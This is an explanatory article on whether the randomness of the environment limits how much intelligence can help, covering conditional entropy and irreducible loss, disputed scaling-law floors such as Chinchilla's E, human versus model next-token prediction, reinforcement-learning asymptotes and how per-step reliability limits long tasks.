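# Is there a ceiling on useful intelligence set by the randomness of the environment?

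## What a ceiling on intelligence would be

Intelligence helps an agent predict what will happen and choose actions that turn out well. Some outcomes, such as the roll of a fair die, depend on things nobody can know in advance, so intelligence does not help predict them. The question is whether enough of the world is like this to limit what a far more intelligent system could achieve. The ceiling for a task is the best performance any agent could reach with given information and a given set of possible actions. Headroom is the gap between present performance, human or artificial, and that ceiling.

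Much of the interest in the question comes from people who study artificial intelligence (AI). If the best possible performance at important tasks is only slightly above the human level, a far more intelligent system gains little from its intelligence. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, applies this to a struggle for control between people and a superintelligent AI. People might not be at much of a disadvantage if they are already near the ceiling on many skills, but they would be at a serious one if they are far below it. The gap between human performance and the ceiling also affects takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. AI systems that help to build their successors can speed up progress only as long as greater skill at research still brings better results.

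In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people are already close to the limit of performance at political forecasting and persuasion. Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argue for diminishing returns to intelligence in long-range strategy and other open-ended work. On the other side, *AI is not normal technology* replies directly to Narayanan and Kapoor, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026), think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, rejects both extremes and wants people to ask, field by field, how much being smarter helps.

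### Uncertainty in the world and in the predictor

Information theory gives the idea of a ceiling on prediction an exact form. Write Y for the outcome and X for whatever the predictor can observe beforehand. The entropy of Y is

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂ (1/p(y))

where p(y) is the true probability of each outcome and the sum runs over all of them. The term log₂ (1/p(y)) is a measure of surprise: 1 bit for an event with probability one half, about 6.6 bits for an event with probability one in a hundred. Entropy is average surprise. A fair coin has 1 bit of it and a two-headed coin has none. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.)

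Conditional entropy, written H(Y|X), is the average surprise about Y that remains for someone who knows X and the true probabilities of Y given X. It is the average of the entropy of Y at each value of X, weighted by how often that value occurs. This is the environmental entropy of the task, the uncertainty that remains after the best possible use of the available information.

A real predictor states probabilities of its own, q(y|x), and these may be wrong. Its cross-entropy loss is the average penalty, log₂ (1/q), for the probability it gave to what actually came next. Developers train language models on this loss, with the next word as Y and the preceding text as X. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the stated probabilities are from the true ones:

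KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(y|x) log₂ (p(y|x) / q(y|x)), averaged over X.

It is zero when q matches p everywhere and positive otherwise. Now log (1/q) equals log (1/p) plus log (p/q), so the loss splits exactly in two:

cross-entropy loss = H(Y|X) + KL(P‖Q).

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives the limit on prediction from this identity. A predictor that states the true probabilities has a loss of H(Y|X), and no predictor can have less, so H(Y|X) is the irreducible loss. It depends on the relation between the outcome and the available information. The KL term is the reducible loss, which comes from the predictor. No amount of internal processing can lower the irreducible loss, because processing X cannot create information about Y that X lacks.

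*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that nobody can tell from a model's loss on a word how much is inherent and how much is the model's own error, at least not without asking people how predictable the word was. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) estimates the inherent part indirectly, by fitting a curve to the loss as models grow and taking the constant in the curve as the entropy of the data.

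The identity also compares every predictor with one that already knows the true probabilities, but a real agent has to learn them. Genewein and colleagues describe the theoretical best case, an idealised learner called Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run in full. It has the smallest total prediction error of any learner on average over all computable environments, but it still makes errors while the evidence comes in. Some of the KL term is therefore due to a lack of data, and a more intelligent predictor with the same few observations could not remove all of it.

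### Rain on seven days in ten

Suppose it rains on 70% of days in a town and forecasters have no other information. The environmental entropy is 0.7 × log₂ (1/0.7) + 0.3 × log₂ (1/0.3), or 0.88 bits a day. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance every morning has an average loss of 0.88 bits a day, the lowest possible. Announcing 50% raises the loss to 1 bit, of which 0.12 is KL divergence, and announcing 90% raises it to 1.10 bits, of which 0.22 is KL divergence.

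People who grade forecasts often use the Brier score instead, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. Lower is better. For a forecaster who always announces q when the true probability is p, the expected score is

p(1−p) + (q−p)².

As before, the Brier score splits into a floor, p(1−p), which comes from the weather, and a squared error, which comes from the forecaster. With p at 0.7, the floor is 0.21. The colleagues who announce 50% and 90% both score 0.25 (the Brier score penalizes overconfidence less than the logarithmic loss does). A score of 0.21 is the best possible in this town, though it might look poor to someone who takes zero as the target.

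Next, the town installs a sensor. Its reading divides the days into two equally common groups, one with a 95% chance of rain and one with a 45% chance. The average is still 70%, so the climate is the same. The entropy is 0.29 bits for the first group and 0.99 bits for the second, which averages to 0.64 bits.

| Information | Best forecast | Lowest possible loss | Lowest possible Brier score | Most yes-or-no calls anyone can get right |
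|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run rate only | 70% every day | 0.88 bits | 0.21 | 70% |
| Long-run rate and sensor | 95% or 45% | 0.64 bits | 0.15 | 75% |

The sensor has lowered the floor by more than a quarter on either score without making the forecaster more intelligent. Majumdar defines a "reliability ceiling" as the share of the outcome's entropy that the available information can resolve, and the sensor raises it from 0 to 0.27. Majumdar argues that a further medical test likewise raises the ceiling on diagnosis, and that a document search raises the ceiling on factual questions.

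Majumdar also includes tasks such as creative writing, where no added context would settle the output because correctness depends on the reader. In a story, high entropy over the next sentence means that many continuations are possible, but it doesn't limit how good the chosen one can be. Entropy can also be high for computer code, because many different programs meet the same specification. Majumdar handles this by counting all programs that pass the same tests as one output, which reduces the entropy to zero when the specification is complete. Anyone stating a ceiling therefore has to decide first which outcomes count as different.

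The available actions matter as much as information. Say a market trader loses €100 of stock whenever rain catches the stall uncovered, and can hire a cover for €60 a day. Without the sensor, the best policy is to hire the cover every day, because going without it loses €70 a day on average. With the sensor, the trader hires it only on days in the 95% group, and the average daily cost falls to €52.50. Perfect foresight would lower it to €42. But if someone offers a cover for €20, the best policy is to hire it every day. The sensor then has no value, and the trader is better off than an all-knowing rival who can hire only the €60 cover.

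A ceiling depends on the task, the information available and the possible actions. "The ceiling on business strategy" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what the strategist can find out and do. This weakens any argument that treats today's ceiling as permanent, because intelligent agents build sensors to get more information and invent new ways to act. In particle physics, for example, Amodei argues that more intelligence would not help much with the data physicists have now, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

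### Tic-tac-toe, chess and pinball

AI Impacts uses three games to show that the headroom above human play can vary widely. In tic-tac-toe, almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw, so people are already at the ceiling and a superintelligence could play no better.

Chess can be played far better than the best people play it. Players' strength is usually given as an Elo rating, which rises with wins over strong opponents. Stafford, in *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, gives the highest human rating ever as 2882, Magnus Carlsen's, and puts the best engines above 3600. Human and engine ratings are only roughly comparable, since engines mostly play one another, but if they were on the same scale, Elo's formula would give Carlsen under 2% of the points in a match against one of these engines.

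Pinball is at the other extreme. Once the ball has bounced more than a few times, no player, however intelligent, can predict where it will come down, because each bounce magnifies tiny differences in its path. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, call this a "low ceiling". Headroom is small because the task is too hard for anyone, whereas in tic-tac-toe it is small because the task is so easy. The low ceiling applies to planning the ball's path, but not necessarily to the score. AI Impacts allows that a machine could still win through faster reactions or through shots that avoid the most chaotic parts of the board. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of the paper goes further and describes the purpose of intelligence as avoiding chaos, as an expert does by keeping the ball where they can control it.

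It is hard to tell which of the three games a real task resembles, because when a good AI system and a good human expert perform about equally, both may be at the ceiling or both may be far below it. In 1997, the IBM computer Deep Blue narrowly beat the chess player Garry Kasparov, then rated 2795. Engines have since reached ratings some 800 points above Kasparov's, so neither player was close to perfect play, though an observer at the time could have concluded that both were.

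### Four claims that go by similar names

Writers on this subject use "limits" and "diminishing returns" in at least four senses, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

A hard ceiling on intelligence is a level that no agent can pass. The Conversation's *Will AI take over?* argues that quantum uncertainty and chaos make the universe unpredictable beyond a certain level of detail, so a growing intelligence must at some point stop improving its predictions, and there is no risk of a runaway AI. The premise is reasonable, but the conclusion does not follow, because a ceiling far above human performance would leave plenty of room for a runaway. The plateau of one kind of system is also easy to mistake for the ceiling of the task. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists several places where AI might level off. Some are limits of intelligence itself, since even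 an optimal reasoner must run experiments and may face intractable predictions. Others are lower limits set by silicon chips, neural networks as a method, or the training data, and a different system might pass those.

Diminishing returns means that each further unit of intelligence or compute adds less performance. This can happen without a ceiling, as with a logarithm, which grows more and more slowly but eventually passes every level. Whether returns diminish also depends on the scale used to measure performance. Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of an underlying strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of a win, so steady progress in Elo is exponential progress in strength. Similarly, a machine that goes from doing 99% of tasks correctly to 99.9% gains less than one percentage point but runs ten times as long between failures. The right scale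 depends on what the user needs.

Rising cost per gain concerns the making of intelligence and not its use. Ord takes the standard model from the economist Charles Jones, in which the rate of progress in technology is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated effort, while β is above zero and accounts for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, technology grows more slowly than an exponential but never stops growing. For AI, Genewein and colleagues consider the case where linear gains in capability need exponentially more "effective compute", a measure that combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms. They conservatively estimate that effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year. Capability would then climb at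 a steady pace for as long as that growth lasted, and a brilliant system could be very useful even if it were very expensive to build.

Limits of computation apply when the information is sufficient but the calculation is too long. In chess, the rules and the position on the board determine the best move, so the environmental entropy is zero, yet in most positions no player or engine can work through every continuation. Genewein and colleagues list such limits, along with results in logic about questions that no algorithm can settle, separately from the limits that come from incomplete observation. They add that the complexity bounds often describe the worst case, and that approximate methods often do well with far less computation. A better algorithm can make a hard calculation feasible, but it can't make a fair die predictable. Mathematics is the clearest case of a field without such randomness,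 because a statement and its axioms determine whether a proposed proof is correct. Genewein and colleagues say AI has already produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Randomness puts no ceiling on work of this kind, which is limited by computing time or missing ideas, whether the mathematician is human or artificial.

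## The irreducible term in scaling laws

Scaling laws are the usual way to estimate how much of a language model's loss no better model could remove. They are formulas for how the loss falls as developers make models larger and train them on more text. The best-known one dates from 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models to find out how to divide a computing budget between size and data. They then followed their own answer to train a large model called Chinchilla. Their formula is

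L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average loss at the end of training, in nats per token. A token is the unit in which a model reads text, typically a short word or part of a longer one, averaging four to five characters in English. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens of training text. The term A/N^α is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss due to limited data. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, and the exponents α and β determine how fast. E is the loss that would remain if N and D were both infinite.

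### Chinchilla's loss in three parts

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. The published constants, before rounding, are E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. The size term is 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.3392, or 0.085, and the data term is 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.2849, or 0.142. Adding E gives a loss of 1.92 nats, 88% of which is E. If the constants are right, an infinitely large model with unlimited data would have a loss only 12% lower than Chinchilla's. Its average uncertainty about the next token would still be equivalent to a choice among 5.4 equally likely options.

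Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit and got different constants. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 usable training runs from a published chart by reading off the position and colour of each point, which gave them the losses to within about 0.01. Their best fit put E at 1.8172, with a standard error of 0.03, so the original value was about four standard errors too low. The original team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped before reaching the best fit because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them.

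| Chinchilla's loss, in nats per token | Original fit | Re-fit |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Size term | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Share due to E | 88% | 92% |

The two fits give nearly the same total loss, and their values of E differ by only 7%. But the reducible loss fell from 0.23 to 0.16 nats, or by almost a third. Because E is much larger than the other two terms, a small percentage error in E causes a large percentage error in the estimate of how much better a model could get.

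### A constant below all the data

The re-fit corrected a mistake, but its E is still an extrapolation. The largest models in the data had a little over 16 billion parameters, and the chart's loss scale stops at 2.00 nats, which is above both values of E. Researchers get E by assuming that the curve keeps its shape to infinity and calculating the loss it would approach.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how loosely such data determine the curve. They took four published sets of training runs, fitted the Chinchilla formula by the standard method, and then searched for other values of the five constants that matched the data at least as well. They extended these curves to 300 times the largest amount of training compute in each set. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between curves by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this difference came from poor fitting,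 since the standard method gave errors 2% to 180% above the smallest possible. Better fitting would not remove all of it, because on a set of artificial data, two fits with errors within 1% of the minimum still gave compute estimates that differed by a factor of 75.

The constants can trade off against one another, so a higher floor with a steeper approach can fit the same points as a lower floor with a gentler one. For example, the floor, E, and the data exponent, β, both rose in the Chinchilla re-fit, with β going from 0.28 to 0.37.

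Leaving E out distorts the exponents too. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that fits without the constant can easily understate the exponents by more than a factor of two. Suppose an infinitely large model with the original Chinchilla constants goes from 140 billion to 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. The data term falls almost by half, from 0.274 to 0.142, but the total loss falls only 7%, from 1.97 to 1.84. Someone who fits a curve without a constant to those two totals gets an exponent of 0.03 instead of 0.28, and may conclude that more data hardly helps. The two totals alone are compatible with both a fairly quick approach to a high floor and a very slow approach to zero, and only the first involves a ceiling.

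E is a known entropy in experiments where the researchers write the rule that generates the data. Barkeshli and colleagues also trained small models to predict a random walk on a network of about 8,000 points, where each step goes to a randomly chosen neighbour. The points have 13 neighbours on average, so each step carries about 2.6 nats of entropy, which is the floor on the loss. A predictor that only counts past moves has an expected loss equal to that entropy plus a term that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/D.

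Nobody has such a rule for English, but theorists still often treat E as the entropy of the text. *Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines it that way at the outset. This does no harm there, because the paper is about how fast the reducible loss shrinks, but it doesn't make the fitted constant a measurement of entropy. The value of E also matters most at large compute budgets, where there are the fewest data. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) notes that with enough compute the formula reduces to E and every way of dividing the budget becomes equally good.

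### Two formulas, two floors for code

The choice of formula can matter more than the quality of the fit. Kaplan and colleagues' earlier scaling law, proposed in 2020, has no constant term, so its loss approaches zero as parameters and data increase. Barkeshli and colleagues say the Chinchilla formula lacks strong theoretical support and often fits worse than separate curves for model size and data, each with its own constant.

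*Scaling Laws for Code* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) shows that two reasonable formulas can give very different values for the irreducible term, E. The researchers trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on 2 to 128 billion tokens of public computer code, then measured the loss on 6.3 million tokens of private production code. The Chinchilla formula gave an E of 0.2193. Farseer, a newer formula in which the benefit of extra data depends on model size, gave an E of 0.0000008.

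Farseer fitted the 117 runs slightly better than the Chinchilla formula, with an average error of 0.82% against 1.03%. It also predicted three larger test runs clearly better, with errors of 0.1% to 1.0% against 1.7% to 3.5%. The best of those runs had a loss of 0.254. The model is already close to the limit if the Chinchilla formula is right, because 86% of that loss would be irreducible, but almost none of it would be if Farseer is right.

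Farseer did better in the test runs, but the largest model tested had only 6.4 billion parameters. In the fitted Farseer formula, one part of the loss depends on model size alone, and it doesn't fall to 0.01 until the model has more than a trillion parameters. A formula that is accurate to 1% at 6 billion parameters can still be a poor guide to the loss at that size.

Luo and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a floor near zero. A model that takes in 4,096 tokens at once can predict the last token from the 4,095 before it. A sequence that long will almost never occur twice, even in a collection of trillions of tokens, so it almost always has exactly one continuation in the data. The observed probability of that continuation is then 1, and the entropy is zero.

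The same reasoning would make coin flips predictable. Suppose someone records a trillion flips of a fair coin and looks at the hundred flips before each one. There are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of a hundred flips, so almost certainly none occurs twice in the record, and each is followed by only one outcome. A model could memorise the record and have no loss on it, but its average loss on new flips would still be at least 1 bit per flip. The argument is about the entropy of a finite sample, whereas environmental entropy, H(Y|X), is a property of the source that keeps producing new text.

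Luo and colleagues partly concede this by allowing that the entropy may stay positive for an idealised source of unlimited data. They also measured their losses on code outside the training set, where memorised continuations are of little use. Unique sequences are not evidence of a low floor, though code may well have one because its syntax and idioms are so repetitive.

### From Shannon's guessing game to long contexts

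Uncertainty about the next word depends on how much of the preceding text the predictor has read, so text has no single entropy. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people read part of a passage and guess the next letter. Their guesses gave upper and lower bounds on the entropy of a letter given the ones before it. The bounds were loose, because a first guess shows which letter someone thinks most likely but not how likely. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King got tighter bounds by having people bet on the next letter, since the size of the bets showed how likely people thought each letter was. As Scheibner, Smith and Bialek point out in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), developers now train language models on essentially this game.

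Shannon thought the entropy levelled off once the reader had seen about 100 characters. Hilberg later argued that the same data fit a decline in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of characters seen. In that case, the entropy would approach zero as n grows.

Scheibner and colleagues studied much longer passages. They measured the average loss of each of four open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 30,000 web documents, using contexts of up to about 10,000 characters. At 100 characters the losses lay within Shannon's bounds. At 10,000 they were still falling slowly, with no sign of a plateau. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models agreed almost perfectly. About half of the fall in the models' average uncertainty came from a growing share of tokens they could predict with near certainty, and the rest came from small improvements on the other tokens.

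These losses are only upper bounds on the entropy. They are consistent with Hilberg's idea that the entropy eventually vanishes, although the decline is much slower than it seemed from the short passages. Poems had a higher loss than web pages or Wikipedia, and their loss did seem to reach a plateau. Scheibner and colleagues can't tell whether that is due to poetry itself or to how much of it was in the models' training data.

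In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) estimated how quickly the entropy of the next token falls as the context grows. They trained small models from scratch on two collections, one of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and one of Wikipedia articles, and measured the loss at each context length. In their theory, the entropy given n earlier tokens approaches a final value, the entropy rate, and the excess over that value shrinks as n^−γ. They estimated γ at 0.325 for the stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia. If the pattern holds at every length, doubling the context removes about 20% of the remaining excess for the stories and 17% for Wikipedia.

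The theory also explains why more training data lowers the loss. The statistical link between two words weakens with the distance between them, so a model needs more training text to distinguish the longer links from noise. With more data, it can use more of the context, and its loss falls along with the entropy. Cagnetta and colleagues combined γ with the rate at which the links weaken to calculate how fast the loss should fall as training data grow. The predicted rate closely matched their training runs.

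A model with a fixed context window (the most text it can take in at once) therefore can't reach the entropy rate if context beyond that window would lower the entropy further. However much data it trains on, its loss can't fall below the entropy of the text given that much context. An E fitted to models with a 2,000-token window is at best an estimate of this limit, and a longer window would lower it, just as the rain sensor lowered the forecaster's floor.

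*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) offers an explanation for why the decline goes on for so long. A reader starts a document without knowing exactly which "grammar" (all the regularities of the text) produced it, and learns more about that grammar as the text continues. If this is right, some of the entropy at short contexts is uncertainty about the grammar, which more reading can remove.

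### A floor for web text from August 2026

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) estimates a range for the floor on recent text. Different models split text into tokens differently, and longer tokens have more loss each, so a figure in nats per token means little unless the reader knows which tokenizer (the program that splits the text) was used. The paper therefore measures loss per byte. In English text, a byte is nearly always one character.

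They used 96 passages from web pages collected in August 2026, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training, and gave each model up to 1,024 tokens of each passage. They then fitted a single floor to 28 sets of models from five families, with a separate curve above the floor for each family. The best-fitting floor was 0.317 nats per byte. When they fixed the floor at other values and refitted the curves, floors from 0.260 to 0.352 kept the error within about 1.26 times the minimum.

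DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had already reached a loss of 0.334 on these passages. The irreducible loss can't be higher than a loss that a model has achieved on the same source, so the range was cut off there, leaving 0.260 to 0.334. This range is meant to test how sensitive the conclusions are to the irreducible loss, not to express the full uncertainty.

At the best estimate of the irreducible loss, about 5% of DeepSeek's loss is reducible. This share rises to 22% at the bottom of the estimate's range and falls to zero at the top. So we can't tell from the fit whether a leading model of 2026 has no reducible loss left on this task or could still remove about a fifth of its loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the uncertainty about the irreducible loss the most important limitation of their results.

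Older text is less reliable for this purpose. For C4, a collection of web pages from 2019, one analysis in the same paper uses an earlier estimate of the floor, 0.437 nats per byte. Two models in the paper, DeepSeek-V3-Base (0.430) and GLM-4.5-Base (0.417), have lower losses than that on C4. The estimate may have been too high, or these models may have memorised some of the pages, and the losses alone aren't enough to tell which.

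In a separate experiment in the same paper, on small models that read one byte at a time, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. The text was web pages selected for educational quality, and the context was only 512 bytes, or roughly a hundred words. The best model they tested under these conditions, Kimi-K2-Base, had a loss of 0.638 bits per byte. In nats the floor is 0.411, well above the 0.317 for the August pages. Both the text and the context differ between the two experiments, so we can't tell from the gap how much each contributes, but it would be a mistake to quote either figure as the entropy of English.

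### What the floor limits

E estimates the floor on loss for a narrow task, predicting the next piece of a particular kind of text from a particular amount of context. The case that this floor is well above zero is fairly strong. Writers can continue most sentences in several ways, and no model can determine from the context which one a stranger chose. Even the lowest floor that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues retain for the August pages is more than three quarters of the loss of the best model they tested. The floor's exact height is much less certain, and so is how much further the loss can fall.

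The irreducible term, E, sets a minimum loss but does not limit ability. A web page might list large numbers, each followed by its prime factors. Each number determines its factors, so the factors have no entropy and add nothing to E. But a model whose loss equals E must give those factors a probability of 1, which requires being able to factor the numbers. Whoever wrote the page did not need that ability, because it is easy to choose the primes first and multiply them. In this respect, the model would be more capable than the people whose text it predicts.

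Passages like this are rare, so they barely affect an average over the whole web. The average loss counts every byte equally, whether it belongs to the last line of a proof or to a choice between "big" and "large". The few hundredths of a nat between a leading model's loss and the floor might mostly reflect trivial choices of style, or they might include much of the hardest reasoning in the text.

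## From prediction loss to ability at tasks

How much the last few hundredths of a nat matter depends on which tokens they come from. Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token solution to a physics problem. For 990 of those tokens, any sensible wording will do. The other ten are tokens such as a minus sign, an exponent or the name of the right equation, and a mistake in any of them ruins the answer. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 at each of the ten, it gets them all right about once in a thousand attempts, since 0.5¹⁰ is about 0.001. If it improves to 0.99 at each, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

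The loss on each decisive token falls from 0.693 to 0.010 nats. This reduces the total loss by 6.8 nats per solution, or an average of 0.007 nats per token. If solutions like these make up 1% of the text, the average loss over all the text falls by only 0.00007 nats. The two published estimates of E for the Chinchilla data differ by more than a thousand times that amount.

Loss can also fall without improving the model's success rate. Suppose that at fifty points in each solution the writer chose between "so" and "therefore", and the model learns to give the writer's choice a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5. The loss then falls by 9.1 nats per solution, more than the ten decisive tokens contributed, but the model solves no more problems. In practice, models tend to improve at both kinds of token together, so loss is still a useful guide during training. But a small gap between a model's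 loss and the floor doesn't mean the model has little ability left to gain.

### Predicting text and writing it

Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. He is replying to the argument that a model can't become more capable than the people who wrote its training text. The list of prime factors described above is one example. Another is a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash function turns a piece of text into a short code that is easy to compute and extremely hard to reverse. To predict the text that follows each hash, a model would have to reverse the function, which the person who made the list never had to do.

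Predicting ordinary writing is similarly demanding. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper from the earlier sections means forecasting the outcome of the experiment. A writer may spend days on a passage that the model has to predict token by token, with a limited number of calculation steps for each. Predicting which mistake someone will make also requires knowledge about that person that they don't need in order to make it.

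These examples have very different amounts of entropy. A hash almost always determines a short original text, so the obstacle is computation. An experiment can depend on facts that the paper's earlier sections don't contain, and then even a perfect predictor would have some loss. Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that hears someone inventing nonsense words and gives a 20% probability to the next one, "mongo". That would be remarkable, since a blind guess among 50,000 words would have a loss of 10.8 nats, but the mind would still have a loss of 1.6 nats.

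Yudkowsky also calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that the prediction task is harder than being a human. Several readers objected in the comments that the comparison has no definite meaning until someone specifies how well each task must be done. Predicting text badly is easy, and a more intelligent agent could also do better at being human. Other readers defended a weaker claim, that training keeps rewarding better prediction after a model passes the human level. This claim is enough to refute the argument for a human ceiling. It doesn't show how far any real model will get, and as one defender noted, the same holds for chess and for calculating digits of pi.

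*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that AI predicts tokens at one level and does something more at others, just as people predict their next sensations at one level and do something more at others. On this view, a related argument that treats "next-token predictor" as a description of what a system is confuses these levels.

### People against GPT-3

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people do at the task language models are trained on. Sixty people worked through passages from the web, guessing the most likely next token each time and then seeing the right one. Over 18,530 guesses, they averaged 29% correct. GPT-3, then one of the strongest models, got 56%, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice did not help much, since the seven people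 who each made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

Part of the gap came from the format. People are not used to dividing text into tokens, and when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. In their second test, which was closer to a measurement of loss, 54 people judged how likely one token was relative to another. They again did worse than small models, although some found the scoring confusing and many may have been poor at stating probabilities. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have won because they store more general knowledge, and that a good next-token predictor may still be poor at planning.

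The models of that time had much lower loss than people but were much worse at most useful work, so a better-than-human loss did not indicate better-than-human ability. GPT-2, for example, predicted web text better than people did but wrote less coherently. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including details that don't affect whether the text makes sense.

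### Training for success

Developers now follow training on text with reinforcement learning. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and the training procedure makes the successful attempts more likely. The entropy of text doesn't limit this process. If a thousand proofs would pass, a model that always writes the same one gets full marks, though it would be bad at predicting which proof a particular mathematician wrote. Only randomness in whether an attempt succeeds sets a limit. A model rewarded for predicting fair coin flips correctly would stay at 50% accuracy however long it trained.

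Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on how success grows with this kind of training. They worked mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems that a program could mark. Its success rate on 1,000 problems held back from training followed an S-shaped curve:

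R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the starting success rate. A is the asymptote, the success rate the curve approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For the paper's main recipe, A was 0.61, B was 1.92 and C_mid was about 2,500 GPU-hours. On that curve, ten times C_mid brings 99% of the total gain, so more compute adds little after that unless something else changes.

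Several changes to the recipe did move the asymptote.

| Change | A before | A after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer (early recipe) | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.61 | 0.645 |
| 2,048 attempts per training step instead of 768 | 0.61 | 0.645 |
| A larger model, Llama-4 Scout | 0.61 | 0.71 |

Three repeats of the main recipe gave values of A within 0.015 of one another, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise. Most of their other choices, such as how to average the errors across attempts, changed how fast the model approached the asymptote but left its height about the same. Removing single components from the finished recipe also barely changed A, even when the component was the more precise arithmetic that had helped so much earlier. So different recipes can share an asymptote, and longer attempts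 or a larger model can raise it.

Every problem in the set has a definite answer, so the ceiling of the task is a 100% success rate, apart from any mistakes in the answer key. None of these asymptotes is that ceiling. A model that levels off at 61% has reached a limit of its size, training and working space, and a different model can pass it, as Scout did.

The asymptote A, like E, depends on the formula used. For their longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted two curves to the first half and checked them against the rest. The S-shaped curve gave an A of 0.645, and the run did level off near 0.65, while a power law gave 1.0. Shorter runs may not reach a plateau. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that the plateau usually appears only late in training, after more compute than most projects have. Before that, a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which has no asymptote,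 fits just as well. Predictions from either formula were reliable only up to about twice the compute used for the fit, and they were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

### One failure in two hundred steps

Many useful tasks take a long series of steps, and small differences in reliability then have large effects. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single failure ruins the task. A task of H steps succeeds with probability p^H. Setting this equal to one half and taking logarithms gives the length of task that the agent finishes half the time:

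H = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success per step | Steps finished half the time | Steps finished nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 21 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.693 divided by the failure rate, so halving the failure rate doubles H. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this result in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. They cite the research organisation METR, which found that the length of software task leading models finish half the time had been doubling every seven months. Under the formula, each doubling needs a smaller gain in accuracy per step than the one before, so steady exponential growth in task length can look like a plateau on a test of single steps.

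Randomness in the environment can limit the length of the tasks an agent can complete. Suppose that 0.5% of steps fail for reasons nobody could foresee, such as a supplier going bankrupt overnight. An agent that also makes its own mistakes on 1% of steps has a 50% chance of finishing a 46-step task. If it stops making mistakes, it has the same chance of finishing a 138-step task, and greater intelligence can't extend that length by avoiding more errors.

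But the cap assumes that every failure is final. If the agent checks each step, notices 90% of the failures, and redoes those steps, the share of steps that end in an unnoticed failure falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, and the length rises from 138 steps to about 1,380. If it notices 99% of failures, the length rises to nearly 14,000. Redoing steps adds little work, because the agent repeats fewer than one in two hundred. The bankruptcies are as unpredictable as before, but most of them now cause only a delay. Randomness still caps the length of a task when nobody can detect a failure in time or undo it, as with a botched operation or a secret sent to the wrong person.

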